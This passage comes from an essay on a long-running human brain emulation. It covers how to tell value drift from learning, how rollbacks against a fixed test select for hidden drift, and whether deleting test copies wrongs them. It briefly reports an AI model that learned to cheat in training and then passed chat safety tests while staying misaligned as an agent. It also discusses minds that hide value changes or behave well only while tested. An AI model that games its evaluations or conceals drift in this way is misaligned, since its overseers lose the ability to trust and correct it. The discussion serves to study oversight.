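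Repeated testing also affects which kinds of drift survive. Suppose half of all sudden drift is open, such as a new contempt for strangers that shows up in many answers, and the test catches 95% of it. The other half is hidden in subjects the questions don't cover, and the test catches 20% of it. Among the cases that survive the rollbacks, hidden ones outnumber open ones by 16 to 1. If the veteran then passes the same test, that is very weak evidence that her values are intact, because the operator has already rolled back every version of her that failed.

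Clymer and colleagues' Alignment Drift Hypothesis concerns the same kind of selection by fixed, unreliable measures, but among AI systems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an AI model that became misaligned after learning to cheat in training. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when carrying out tasks as an agent. Training changes a model directly, whereas a rollback only discards some versions of Ana, but in both cases passing the test becomes poor evidence about anything the test doesn't cover.

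The operator can protect against this by keeping a second set of questions that never influences a rollback. If the long-running emulation disagrees with fresh copies much more often on these than on the questions used for rollbacks, the rollbacks have probably selected for passing the test. The second set stops being useful for this once anyone orders a rollback because of it.

Limiting the number of retries also helps. An interval without drift has a 0.1% chance of failing three times in a row, so a run of 100 such intervals has about a 10% chance of including at least one that does. After a third failure, the operator should stop retrying and look for a cause in that decade, or for drift already in the checkpoint that an earlier test missed.

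## Which answer should prevail

Suppose the operator has finished the tests, and 22 of Ana's 50 changed answers are still in dispute. On each one, a fully briefed fresh copy keeps the old answer and the veteran keeps the new one. By the earlier estimate, about 12 of these changes are drift and 10 are learning, but nobody can tell which are which. The operator still has to do something about the irreplaceable resource, so it must decide whose answer to follow.

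More testing might reduce the 22, but it wouldn't show who has the authority to decide. Someone who knew the full history of every change could still ask why Ana at 40 should judge which reasons are good.

### The case for each of them

The fresh copy has the values of the person the project's founders chose. They may have interviewed dozens of candidates and picked Ana because she was fair and careful. Nobody picked the veteran, who is the person Ana turned into.

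The veteran may sincerely approve of how she has changed, but people usually approve of the values they now hold. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that this kind of self-approval is too easy to get, since a competent brainwasher could produce it too. The same objection applies to the fresh copy's approval of her own values.

One argument for the veteran's answer is that the operator ran it for 1,000 years because 40 years of life had not been enough to answer the question. If the fresh copy's answer prevails in every unexplained disagreement, the project can teach people only what Ana at 40 could be persuaded to accept within a year. Also, only the veteran has held both sets of views, and it gave up the fresh copy's. That is some reason to favor the veteran, although a person who has joined a cult could say the same about herself and her old friends.

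The fresh copy may be horrified by what the veteran has become, but this is weak evidence against the veteran, because people seem to underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people reported having changed a lot in the past decade but expected to change much less in the next. In one of the paper's studies, people would pay $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

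Critics object that these comparisons rest largely on memory. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, as the students on the study-skills course did, the gap could appear even when their predictions are correct. But even a fresh copy with realistic expectations has no experience of how much someone can change in 1,000 years. Suppose she would be shocked by 90% of the changes due to drift and 80% of those due to learning (invented figures). Her shock would then raise a 30% probability of drift to about 33%.

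### The Russian who bound his later self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

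Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A later request doesn't override an earlier one if addiction, pain or extreme temptation has clouded the person's judgement, but nothing has clouded the Russian's. So his wife can consider herself still bound only if the man she promised is, in a sense, no longer there. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural because he believes that a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which can weaken.

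Ana might have made the operator promise to ignore any later self who cared less about future people. The connections between her and the veteran are probably much weaker than those between the young Russian and his older self, so the operator has at least as good a reason as the wife to say that the veteran can't cancel the promise.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the argument undermines itself. Parfit accepts that it is less obvious that one self's promise can bind another. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over those 20 years, and may no longer be the self who promised. For Ana's operator, this second point depends on the speed of the emulation. At one subjective year per day, the run takes less than three years, and the same staff can see it through.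 At five times human speed, it takes 200 years, and everyone who made the promise will die before it ends.

Beck's complaint about the inheritance is a serious objection to rolling the veteran back, which would take away centuries of her life. It is a much weaker objection to ignoring her advice, because the resource was never hers and the operator can leave it in the ground without taking anything from her.

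Unlike the Russian's wife, who can't ask the young man whether he would release her from her promise, the operator can ask a fresh copy, who is connected to Ana at 40 about as closely as anyone could be. If the fresh copy hears the veteran's reasons and says, "I see why she changed, so do as she asks," the promise is no longer a reason to refuse the veteran. In the 22 disputed cases, the fresh copy has heard those reasons and has not released the operator.

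The two cases also differ in purpose. The Russian already knew what he wanted done and feared that he would change his mind. Ana agreed to a run of 1,000 years because she did not know the answer, so she could hardly have wanted the operator to treat every new conclusion as corruption.

### Instructions written before dementia

Doctors and families face a real version of this conflict. Suppose a woman who prizes her intellect writes an advance directive saying that nobody should prolong her life if she develops dementia. Years later she has dementia and no longer cares about her intellect, but she enjoys gardening and music.

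In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) defends the authority of directives that people write before they develop dementia. If doctors respect people's decisions only because people usually know their own interests best, such a directive carries little weight, since its writer had never experienced the circumstances it covers. Dworkin thinks a better reason is that autonomy lets people shape a whole life according to their own values, including the part in which they can no longer make decisions. He calls the authority of the earlier decision "precedent autonomy".

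This authority lasts only if the person did not change her mind while she was still competent, a limit that matters a great deal for Ana. Dworkin's example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while he is competent, doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has temporarily deranged him, they should follow the document.

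Like the competent Witness, the veteran can reason, knows what she used to think, and has changed her mind. An argument that favours the earlier self in dementia therefore favours the later self here. Dworkin suggests that a patient with dementia may have lost the relevant capacity if his choices break radically with the values of his earlier life. But an operator who applied this to the veteran would treat any large change of mind as proof of incompetence, however good the reasons for it.

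Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) adds that people often overestimate how badly illness or injury would affect their well-being, and that many adapt better than healthy people expect. A fresh copy could make the same mistake about the veteran. She might assume that anyone who has spent centuries on one question must be miserable, and dismiss the veteran's conclusions for that reason, even though the veteran is content.

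The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* surveys other proposed thresholds. Buchanan and Brock consider the possibility that severe dementia replaces one individual with another. They think the earlier person could still control the successor, through something like a property right, but only if the successor is no longer a person. Jaworska gives authority to the current interests of anyone who still genuinely values things, even if they need help to act on their values. The veteran is clearly a person who still genuinely values things, so it meets both thresholds.

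So both sides of the dispute would probably let the veteran run her own life. This helps the operator less than it seems, because an advance directive concerns the patient's own care, and the operator wants to know what people owe to future people. The veteran's autonomy gives her a strong claim against being rolled back, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to use up a resource because she has concluded that they may. Her competence also doesn't show that her values are sound, since a person's values can drift while their ability to reason stays intact.

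### Giving each self some weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks how someone should make decisions when her values will change. One of his examples is Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities after he retires. His decision can't be reversed. He likes the idea now, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

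Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves with different values, where the present self decides for the group. According to a short summary of the idea, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the present self must give some weight to future selves because the decision affects them. It may also owe some weight to past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is, but the exact weights remain open.

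Suppose the fresh copy rates using up the resource at −10, compared with 0 for keeping it, and the veteran rates it at +4. With equal weights the average is −3, so the operator keeps the resource. The veteran wins only if she has more than about 71% of the weight. If the weights follow the number of years each has lived, the fresh copy gets about 4% and almost always loses. If they reward sacrifice, and the scan destroyed Ana's brain, she gave up her biological life for the project and might deserve a much larger share. (The sum also assumes that a 4 means the same to both of them.)

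A compromise makes sense for Fernando, because his selves are dividing up his own money. Ana's selves disagree about what is right for other people, and averaging their moral views may produce one that neither self would defend. Averaging also gives drifted values some influence merely because somebody now holds them.

### Why a wiser self may not have the last word

One could reply that the veteran is close to an idealised version of Ana, and that an idealised version is right by definition. This reply relies on a theory that Carlsmith examines and calls "idealizing subjectivism". On this theory, what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after some ideal process, such as gaining full information.

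It is hard to say which process. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Reading it might show her something she has missed, or it might amount to brainwashing, but either way she would afterwards be sure that it had shown her something. The order in which she reads things may also matter, so two equally well-informed versions of her could end up with different values.

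She could choose the process by her present preferences, but these may conflict or be mistaken. She could ask what her idealised self would choose, but then she has to say which idealised self. Adding more checks doesn't solve this. Carlsmith considers defining value as what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, if another ten copies would approve each step after a thousand years of their own. He then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

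Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are possible advisers and that a person has to choose which of them to trust. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," he writes. Unlike a counterfactual self, the veteran exists, but she is only one of the people Ana could have become. A second run from the same scan might have produced an equally thoughtful woman who gave different answers. The fresh copy has no automatic authority either, since she is only Ana as she was on the day of the scan.

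A commenter on the essay replied that people can avoid picking one perfect process by taking "little baby steps", with the person at each step approving the next. Carlsmith called this a reasonable version to defer to. The method is less reassuring over 1,000 years, because a quarter of Ana's answers could change through steps too small for anyone to notice. The commenter also expected it to lose its value after a few steps, once it had fixed the most obvious problems.

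Carlsmith himself offers a more useful reply. Even if a person's possible selves disagree about a lot, hardly any would want to devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. Something nearly all of them reject is probably a mistake for her. If the operator could do three separate runs, and all three veterans and the fresh copy refused to starve a city, their agreement would be a good reason to refuse, even if the four disagreed about the resource.

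His argument also assumes that there is no truth about value apart from what people would come to value. Someone who believes in such a truth can say that the veteran is closer to it, just as an astronomer knows more after a lifetime of observations. But the operator would need some way of telling that the veteran had moved towards the truth, and the tests have not provided one for these 22 answers.

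### What happens if the fresh copy always wins

Suppose the project had begun in 1750 with a scan of a thoughtful man who accepted slavery, and the long-running emulation came to oppose it. A fresh copy might listen to the emulation's reasons for a year and still be unconvinced. An operator who reset the emulation to the original scan after every such disagreement would restore a man who accepted slavery each time, and could keep doing so indefinitely.

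*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its methods carry this risk. It describes an institution that designs simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments so that it can avoid them. The institution's values might last even if they were incoherent, because nobody would be able to think far enough to find out. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a community of emulated people whose software resets everyone to an earlier state if a new leader takes power or a different religion becomes dominant. Karnofsky finds this disturbing because it could keep an authoritarian government in place for a very long time, but notes that it could also protect human rights permanently.

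Ana's operator controls one emulation, not a community. The danger is similar, though, if governments or an AI system act on her answers.

Always following the veteran also risks lock-in. If people act irreversibly on her beliefs in year 1,000, they fix those beliefs in place, including the ones that have drifted. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a middle course, in which an institution resists every change except those from a few sources it endorses, such as moral reflection or democratic voting. The operator would still have to tell which changes came from moral reflection.

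### Four rules for the remaining disagreements

**Acting only where both agree** gives the operator 178 answers to act on: the 150 that never changed and the 28 on which the fresh copy adopted the emulation's answer after being briefed. About 3 of those 28 will be drift. On the other 22 questions the operator does nothing, which can amount to taking a side. Leaving the resource in the ground, for example, is what the fresh copy wants, and it leaves people hungry. The rule gives both the emulation and the fresh copy a veto, which most benefits whichever of them prefers things as they are.

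**The operator can take a safe option and wait.** If a dilemma stays unresolved, the institution in *AGI and Lock-in* could choose an option that is not the best but is certainly not catastrophic. The operator might use a tenth of the resource to relieve the worst hunger and reconsider the question in ten years. The table compares the options using invented numbers for how bad each result would be. It treats an answer that changed through drift as wrong and one that changed through learning as right, which will not always be true.

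| Choice | Cost if the veteran drifted (53% likely) | Cost if she learned (47% likely) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use up the resource, as the veteran advises | 100 | 0 | 53 |
| Keep it all, as the fresh copy advises | 0 | 60 | 28 |
| Use a tenth and decide again in ten years | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Waiting is the best choice here, but only once. Two postponements would mean a loss of 40, more than the expected loss from keeping the resource. The operator therefore needs a reason to think ten more years will bring new evidence. If waiting were impossible, these losses would favour the veteran only if the probability of drift were below 37.5%. On a question where her mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, the operator could follow her even if she had probably drifted.

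The operator could refer the question to a panel of copies from different checkpoints, but the choice of checkpoints may decide the result. Suppose the panel has 11 copies, one from year 0 and one from every hundredth year up to 1,000. If Ana changed her answer in year 615 and kept to it, the panel will vote seven to four for the old answer. If she changed it in year 315, the panel will vote seven to four for the new one. The result depends on when she changed her answer, so it doesn't show whether she was right to change it.

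Majority votes are better at removing random drift, which affects some copies and not others. This requires voters from separate runs, and each run takes another 1,000 subjective years. A panel of outsiders needs no extra runs and has no stake in either version of Ana. But outsiders bring their own values, and if those values decide the hard cases, it is unclear why the project needed Ana.

**The answer could be chosen under rules agreed before the scan.** Ana and the operator could write down who decides, on what evidence, and which changes she would welcome. Nobody knows at that point which answers will be in dispute, so nobody can shape the rules to win a particular argument. For example, Ana might agree to accept any new view that made her care about a larger number of distant people, but ask for two independent panels to review any that made her care about fewer.

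Such rules depend on Ana's foresight, and she probably underestimates how much she will change. The veteran also has no say in them. Parfit remarks that future selves, like future generations, "have no vote", and that their interests therefore need protection. One remedy is to require the veteran and a fresh copy to agree on any change to the rules. A drifted veteran then could not free herself from the check, and the copy could not tighten it whenever she disliked a conclusion.

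Probably the most important rule to settle in advance is that a disagreement about what to do in the world doesn't decide what to do to the veteran. An unexplained disagreement can be enough reason to keep the resource in the ground for ten years, but it is a much weaker reason for a rollback, because that would remove the one person who might still be able to explain it.

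## Consent, deletion and the treatment of the copies

To run each of the main tests once, the operator would start about 200 copies of Ana: 10 to find the majority answers, 50 for the stepwise briefings and their comparison group, 20 for the staged disclosures, 99 from the checkpoints and 20 to rerun a single decade. Most would exist for a day or less, but some would live for a year, and the 20 in the rerun would live for ten years. Philosophers disagree about whether switching the copies off would be a minor loss or 200 deaths.

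### Losing an hour or losing a life

According to Parfit, what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. Parfit had taken sleeping pills that erased his memory of the half-hour before he fell asleep. If he solved a problem during that time, he had to write himself a letter, as if to another person, because he would not remember the solution when he woke up.

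A fresh copy who runs for an hour is in a similar position. If the operator ends her and later starts another copy from the scan, the new copy has everything Ana had except that hour. Shulman notes that, on views like Parfit's, replacing an emulation with a copy made the night before may be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out.

Parfit also imagines a scanner that builds a replica of a traveller on Mars but leaves the original on Earth with a few days to live. In a later version of the story (Parfit 1987), the replica tells the dying man not to worry, because it will look after his children and write the book he had planned. Parfit argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, and rejects the natural view that the man's prospects are almost as bad as ordinary death.

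But in both of these cases somebody carries on with the person's life, which a scan in storage does not do. If the operator ends the last fresh copy and never starts another, the only person who continues from Ana at 40 is the veteran, who may have forgotten what Ana was planning to do that week. The comparison with a sleeping pill also gets weaker the longer a copy runs, and hardly applies to one who has lived through a decade.

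*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival, describes two views on whether each running copy is a separate person. Cerullo and Wiley hold that a new copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it is a death. Hayworth holds that identity consists mainly of memories, which might make it permissible to create and delete copies as long as the memories persist.

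A 2020 survey of professional philosophers asked about two related cases:

| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digital emulation replaces someone's brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| A teletransporter rebuilds someone from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

The percentages include people who only leaned towards an answer. In 2009, slightly more respondents favoured survival than death on the teletransporter question, but that survey covered a narrower group of departments. The operator's question is slightly different from both of these, because a philosopher who thinks that uploading kills the original might believe that the emulation is a new person, whom it would be wrong to kill, or that it has no experiences at all.

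The copies' experiences probably count separately, whoever the copies are. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If 20 copies each spend their last hour in fear, that is 20 hours of fear, even if no one has died. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) adds that a mind that could live a long time but dies young may suffer a large deprivation.

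*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) makes the most detailed case against this sort of treatment. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from thousands of brain scans. To make sure her goals are safe, the company watches her constantly, deceives her, alters her values, rolls her back and deletes many copies of her. They list ten ways this process could wrong her, including destruction, deception and confinement. They claim that each of these wrongs has to be avoided or justified, but not that ethical treatment is impossible.

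The operator might reply that Ana's emulations benefit overall, since the veteran has had 1,000 years of life. Bradley and Saad reject this kind of reply when one individual benefits and another is harmed, because a generous gift to a stranger doesn't make up for stealing from you. The reply works better on Parfit's view, where the copies and the veteran are branches of one life.

Doubts about whether emulations are conscious don't remove the problem either. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to assign less than a 1% chance to Emma having interests comparable to a human being's. Even at 1%, deleting Ana's 200 copies means a 1% chance of having killed 200 people.

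### What a rollback takes away

A rollback from year 1,000 to year 610 erases 390 of the veteran's 1,040 years. In proportion, this is like a 40-year-old losing every memory since she was 25. The veteran also loses the friends she made and convictions she formed in those years. On Parfit's view she partly survives, because the woman who restarts at year 610 shares most of her past. Someone who identifies the veteran with her present stream of experience may think she dies.

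People in an online discussion of the hourly reset scheme disagreed in much the same way. One commenter said resetting the scientist amounted to mass murder. Another called the idea hideous and would consider it only because everyone else's lives were at stake. A third thought it was roughly like surgically removing some of a patient's memories, since the scientist restarts straight away.

Some of them would have volunteered. One wanted a few shorter test runs first, and wanted to be in a good mood at the moment the resets would return to. Another had decided at about age ten that they would accept being tormented if it would save the world.

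If each reset is a death, resetting an emulation every hour for 1,000 years would cause nearly nine million deaths. By the same count, letting the emulation run on and checking her against 200 fresh copies that are later deleted would cause 200 deaths, which is far fewer but would still need a very strong justification.

### What Ana can agree to

Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give valid consent. The company can't ask her permission for the process that makes her able to give it. It also can't properly inform her, because her tests depend on deceiving her. And she changes so much that she may not still agree later to what she agreed to earlier.

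Ana is better placed than Emma because she is an adult who can read the plan and refuse before anyone scans her. The operator should still question her carefully. Bradley and Saad point out that doctors need stronger evidence of informed consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment. Ana could try a mild version of what her copies will face by taking a pill like Parfit's under medical supervision and spending half an hour knowing she will forget it. She would have to leave herself a note about how it felt.

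Suppose a fresh copy wakes up, remembers signing the consent form that morning, and says that she no longer wants to be ended. If she is the same person as Ana, she is a competent adult who has changed her mind, and Dworkin's reasoning about the Jehovah's Witness favours her present decision. If she is someone else, Ana had no right to sign away the copy's life. The copy's objection should prevail on either view.

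The operator should ask one fresh copy for consent before starting the others. They all come from the same scan, so if she objects, most of them probably will too. She also needs a real alternative, since asking for her consent means little if the operator will delete her whatever she says.

An emulation's agreement is harder to interpret than its refusal. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. Its approval would be evidence that the copy was good, but not that the procedure was harmless. Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but that consent is not always enough protection. They worry that an unusually compliant individual might copy itself until its copies formed a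 huge exploited underclass.

Ana's operator has a similar temptation to scan someone who doesn't mind being ended 200 times. Such a person may also have unusual views about death and about bringing people into existence, and those views would affect her answers about what we owe to future people.

The veteran may refuse a rollback that Ana accepted at 40. Refusing would be weak evidence of drift, because anyone with 390 years to lose might refuse. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as one safeguard, letting earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto later modifications to it. If the operator extended this to changes caused by ordinary experience, a copy from year 610 could decide whether to undo the veteran's last 390 years. But she would hardly be impartial, since a rollback would let her go on living in the veteran's place.

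The operator rarely needs to delete the veteran against her wishes. They can stop acting on her advice and start a second run from year 610, which takes as much computing as repeating those years after a rollback. Keeping the veteran then requires only extra storage, or extra computing if she stays running. If she is dangerous, the operator can pause her, which would still override her wishes but is reversible.

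### What gentler treatment costs

The 2026 sceptic estimates that an emulation costs about $70 million per subjective year to run. The table applies this figure to 200 copies, on the assumption that running cost is proportional to speed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects this to be roughly true over a wide range of speeds.

| Treatment after the test | Extra cost for 200 copies |
|---|---|
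| End them | None |
| Store their final states | Perhaps 0.1% of the cost of running them |
| Keep them running at a thousandth of human speed | About $14 million per calendar year |
| Give each another 40 subjective years | About $560 billion |

The storage figure comes from Bostrom and Shulman, who suggest it might be a reasonable share of an AI budget to spend on preserving systems when they stop. If storing every final state is too expensive, they propose keeping enough information to reconstruct it. For Ana's copies, that would mean the original scan or checkpoint, everything each copy saw and heard, and any random numbers the software used. However, reconstructing a copy this way means running her through the same experiences again, including any that frightened her.

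Storing the copies avoids an irreversible loss only if somebody eventually restarts them. Bradley and Saad object that backups may reduce wrongful destruction only by multiplying wrongful creation, and ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups. The operator should therefore decide in advance when to restart the copies and who will fund their lives. After the restart, 200 women will remember being Ana, and many will expect to go home to the same family.

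Running the copies slowly only postpones the expense, because each subjective year costs the same. At a thousandth of human speed, nearly three years pass outside during each of a copy's days. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that slowing an emulation saves computing but not memory, so below some speed there is little more to save. Grace reports that Hanson's middle estimate for that speed was a ten-billionth of human speed, and writes that at such speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying." Someone running that slowly since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

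Letting the copies live on at an ordinary speed is the kindest option and by far the most expensive. Together they would live for another 8,000 subjective years, eight times as long as the veteran's run. Some might need long-term care if the emulation was faulty. BioEdge quotes the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg, who worries that a duty not to switch off such "patients" could leave researchers supporting large numbers of them with no realistic chance of a cure.

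The simplest way to reduce these harms is to start fewer copies. With one fresh copy and one copy of the veteran's present state, on about 20 of the 200 questions ordinary inconsistency would make the operator misjudge whether Ana's settled answer had changed. With three of each, the number falls to about 3, and with five of each, to less than 1. Starting six copies instead of ten therefore spares four people but adds two or three mistakes, which seems worth it unless one of those questions is very important.

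The operator could also reuse a fresh copy, first asking her the baseline questions and then briefing her. This roughly halves the number of people in some tests. But she may stick to her earlier answers, and she can't serve as an unbriefed baseline again.

### How the copies' prospects affect their answers

A fresh copy who expects to be ended after the interview may not answer as Ana would have. She might be too frightened to think clearly, or she might draw out her answers to gain time or try to please the operator in the hope of a reprieve. Some of the questions also concern her own situation. If she is asked whether it is wrong to create someone who will live only briefly, she may say yes with a conviction that Ana never had.

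If the long-running emulation expects to live for centuries more, she answers in very different circumstances from a fresh copy. Part of the difference between their answers may therefore come from what each expects to happen next.

The operator can measure the effect of expecting to be ended by promising one group of fresh copies a long life, telling another group that they will be ended that evening, and asking both the 200 questions. Suppose two copies from the same group disagree on 20 questions and two from different groups disagree on 36 (invented figures). By the earlier formula, expecting to be ended has changed about 20 settled answers. If the original test used copies who expected to be ended, as many as 20 of the veteran's 50 apparent changes might be due to the copies' expectation rather than her 1,000 years.

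To run this experiment honestly, the operator would have to delete the second group of copies. Telling them they will be deleted and then sparing them would be kinder, but it would still deceive and frighten them. It would be better to compare copies who will live on with copies who have agreed to storage, since the operator can tell both groups the truth.

Not telling the copies what will happen avoids frightening them, but it deceives them if the operator lets them assume that they will live on. Bradley and Saad point out that an emulation who knows she is being tested may behave well until her release, as a prisoner might, which tempts her testers to make her believe that the situation is real. Hanson imagines emulations agreeing in advance to spend some of their time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. Ana could agree to something similar, or to the one-sided briefings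 used as controls, but general permission to mislead her doesn't obviously cover a lie about whether she will be alive tomorrow.

Such a lie might not work. Ana read the plan before her scan, so every fresh copy remembers it. If the plan calls for 75 fresh copies and one long run, each copy who wakes can work out that she is almost certainly not the one who will live for 1,000 years. A copy who suspects this but isn't told may be more frightened than one who is told the truth.

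The test is kinder and more accurate if the operator promises every copy a continued life, or storage on terms she accepts, because her position is then more like the veteran's. Promising not to roll the veteran back without her agreement also removes one of her main reasons to hide a change in her values. Neither the copies nor the veteran can enforce these promises from inside the operator's computer, so before her scan Ana could insist that an independent trustee hold the money for the copies' upkeep and keep duplicates of their stored states.
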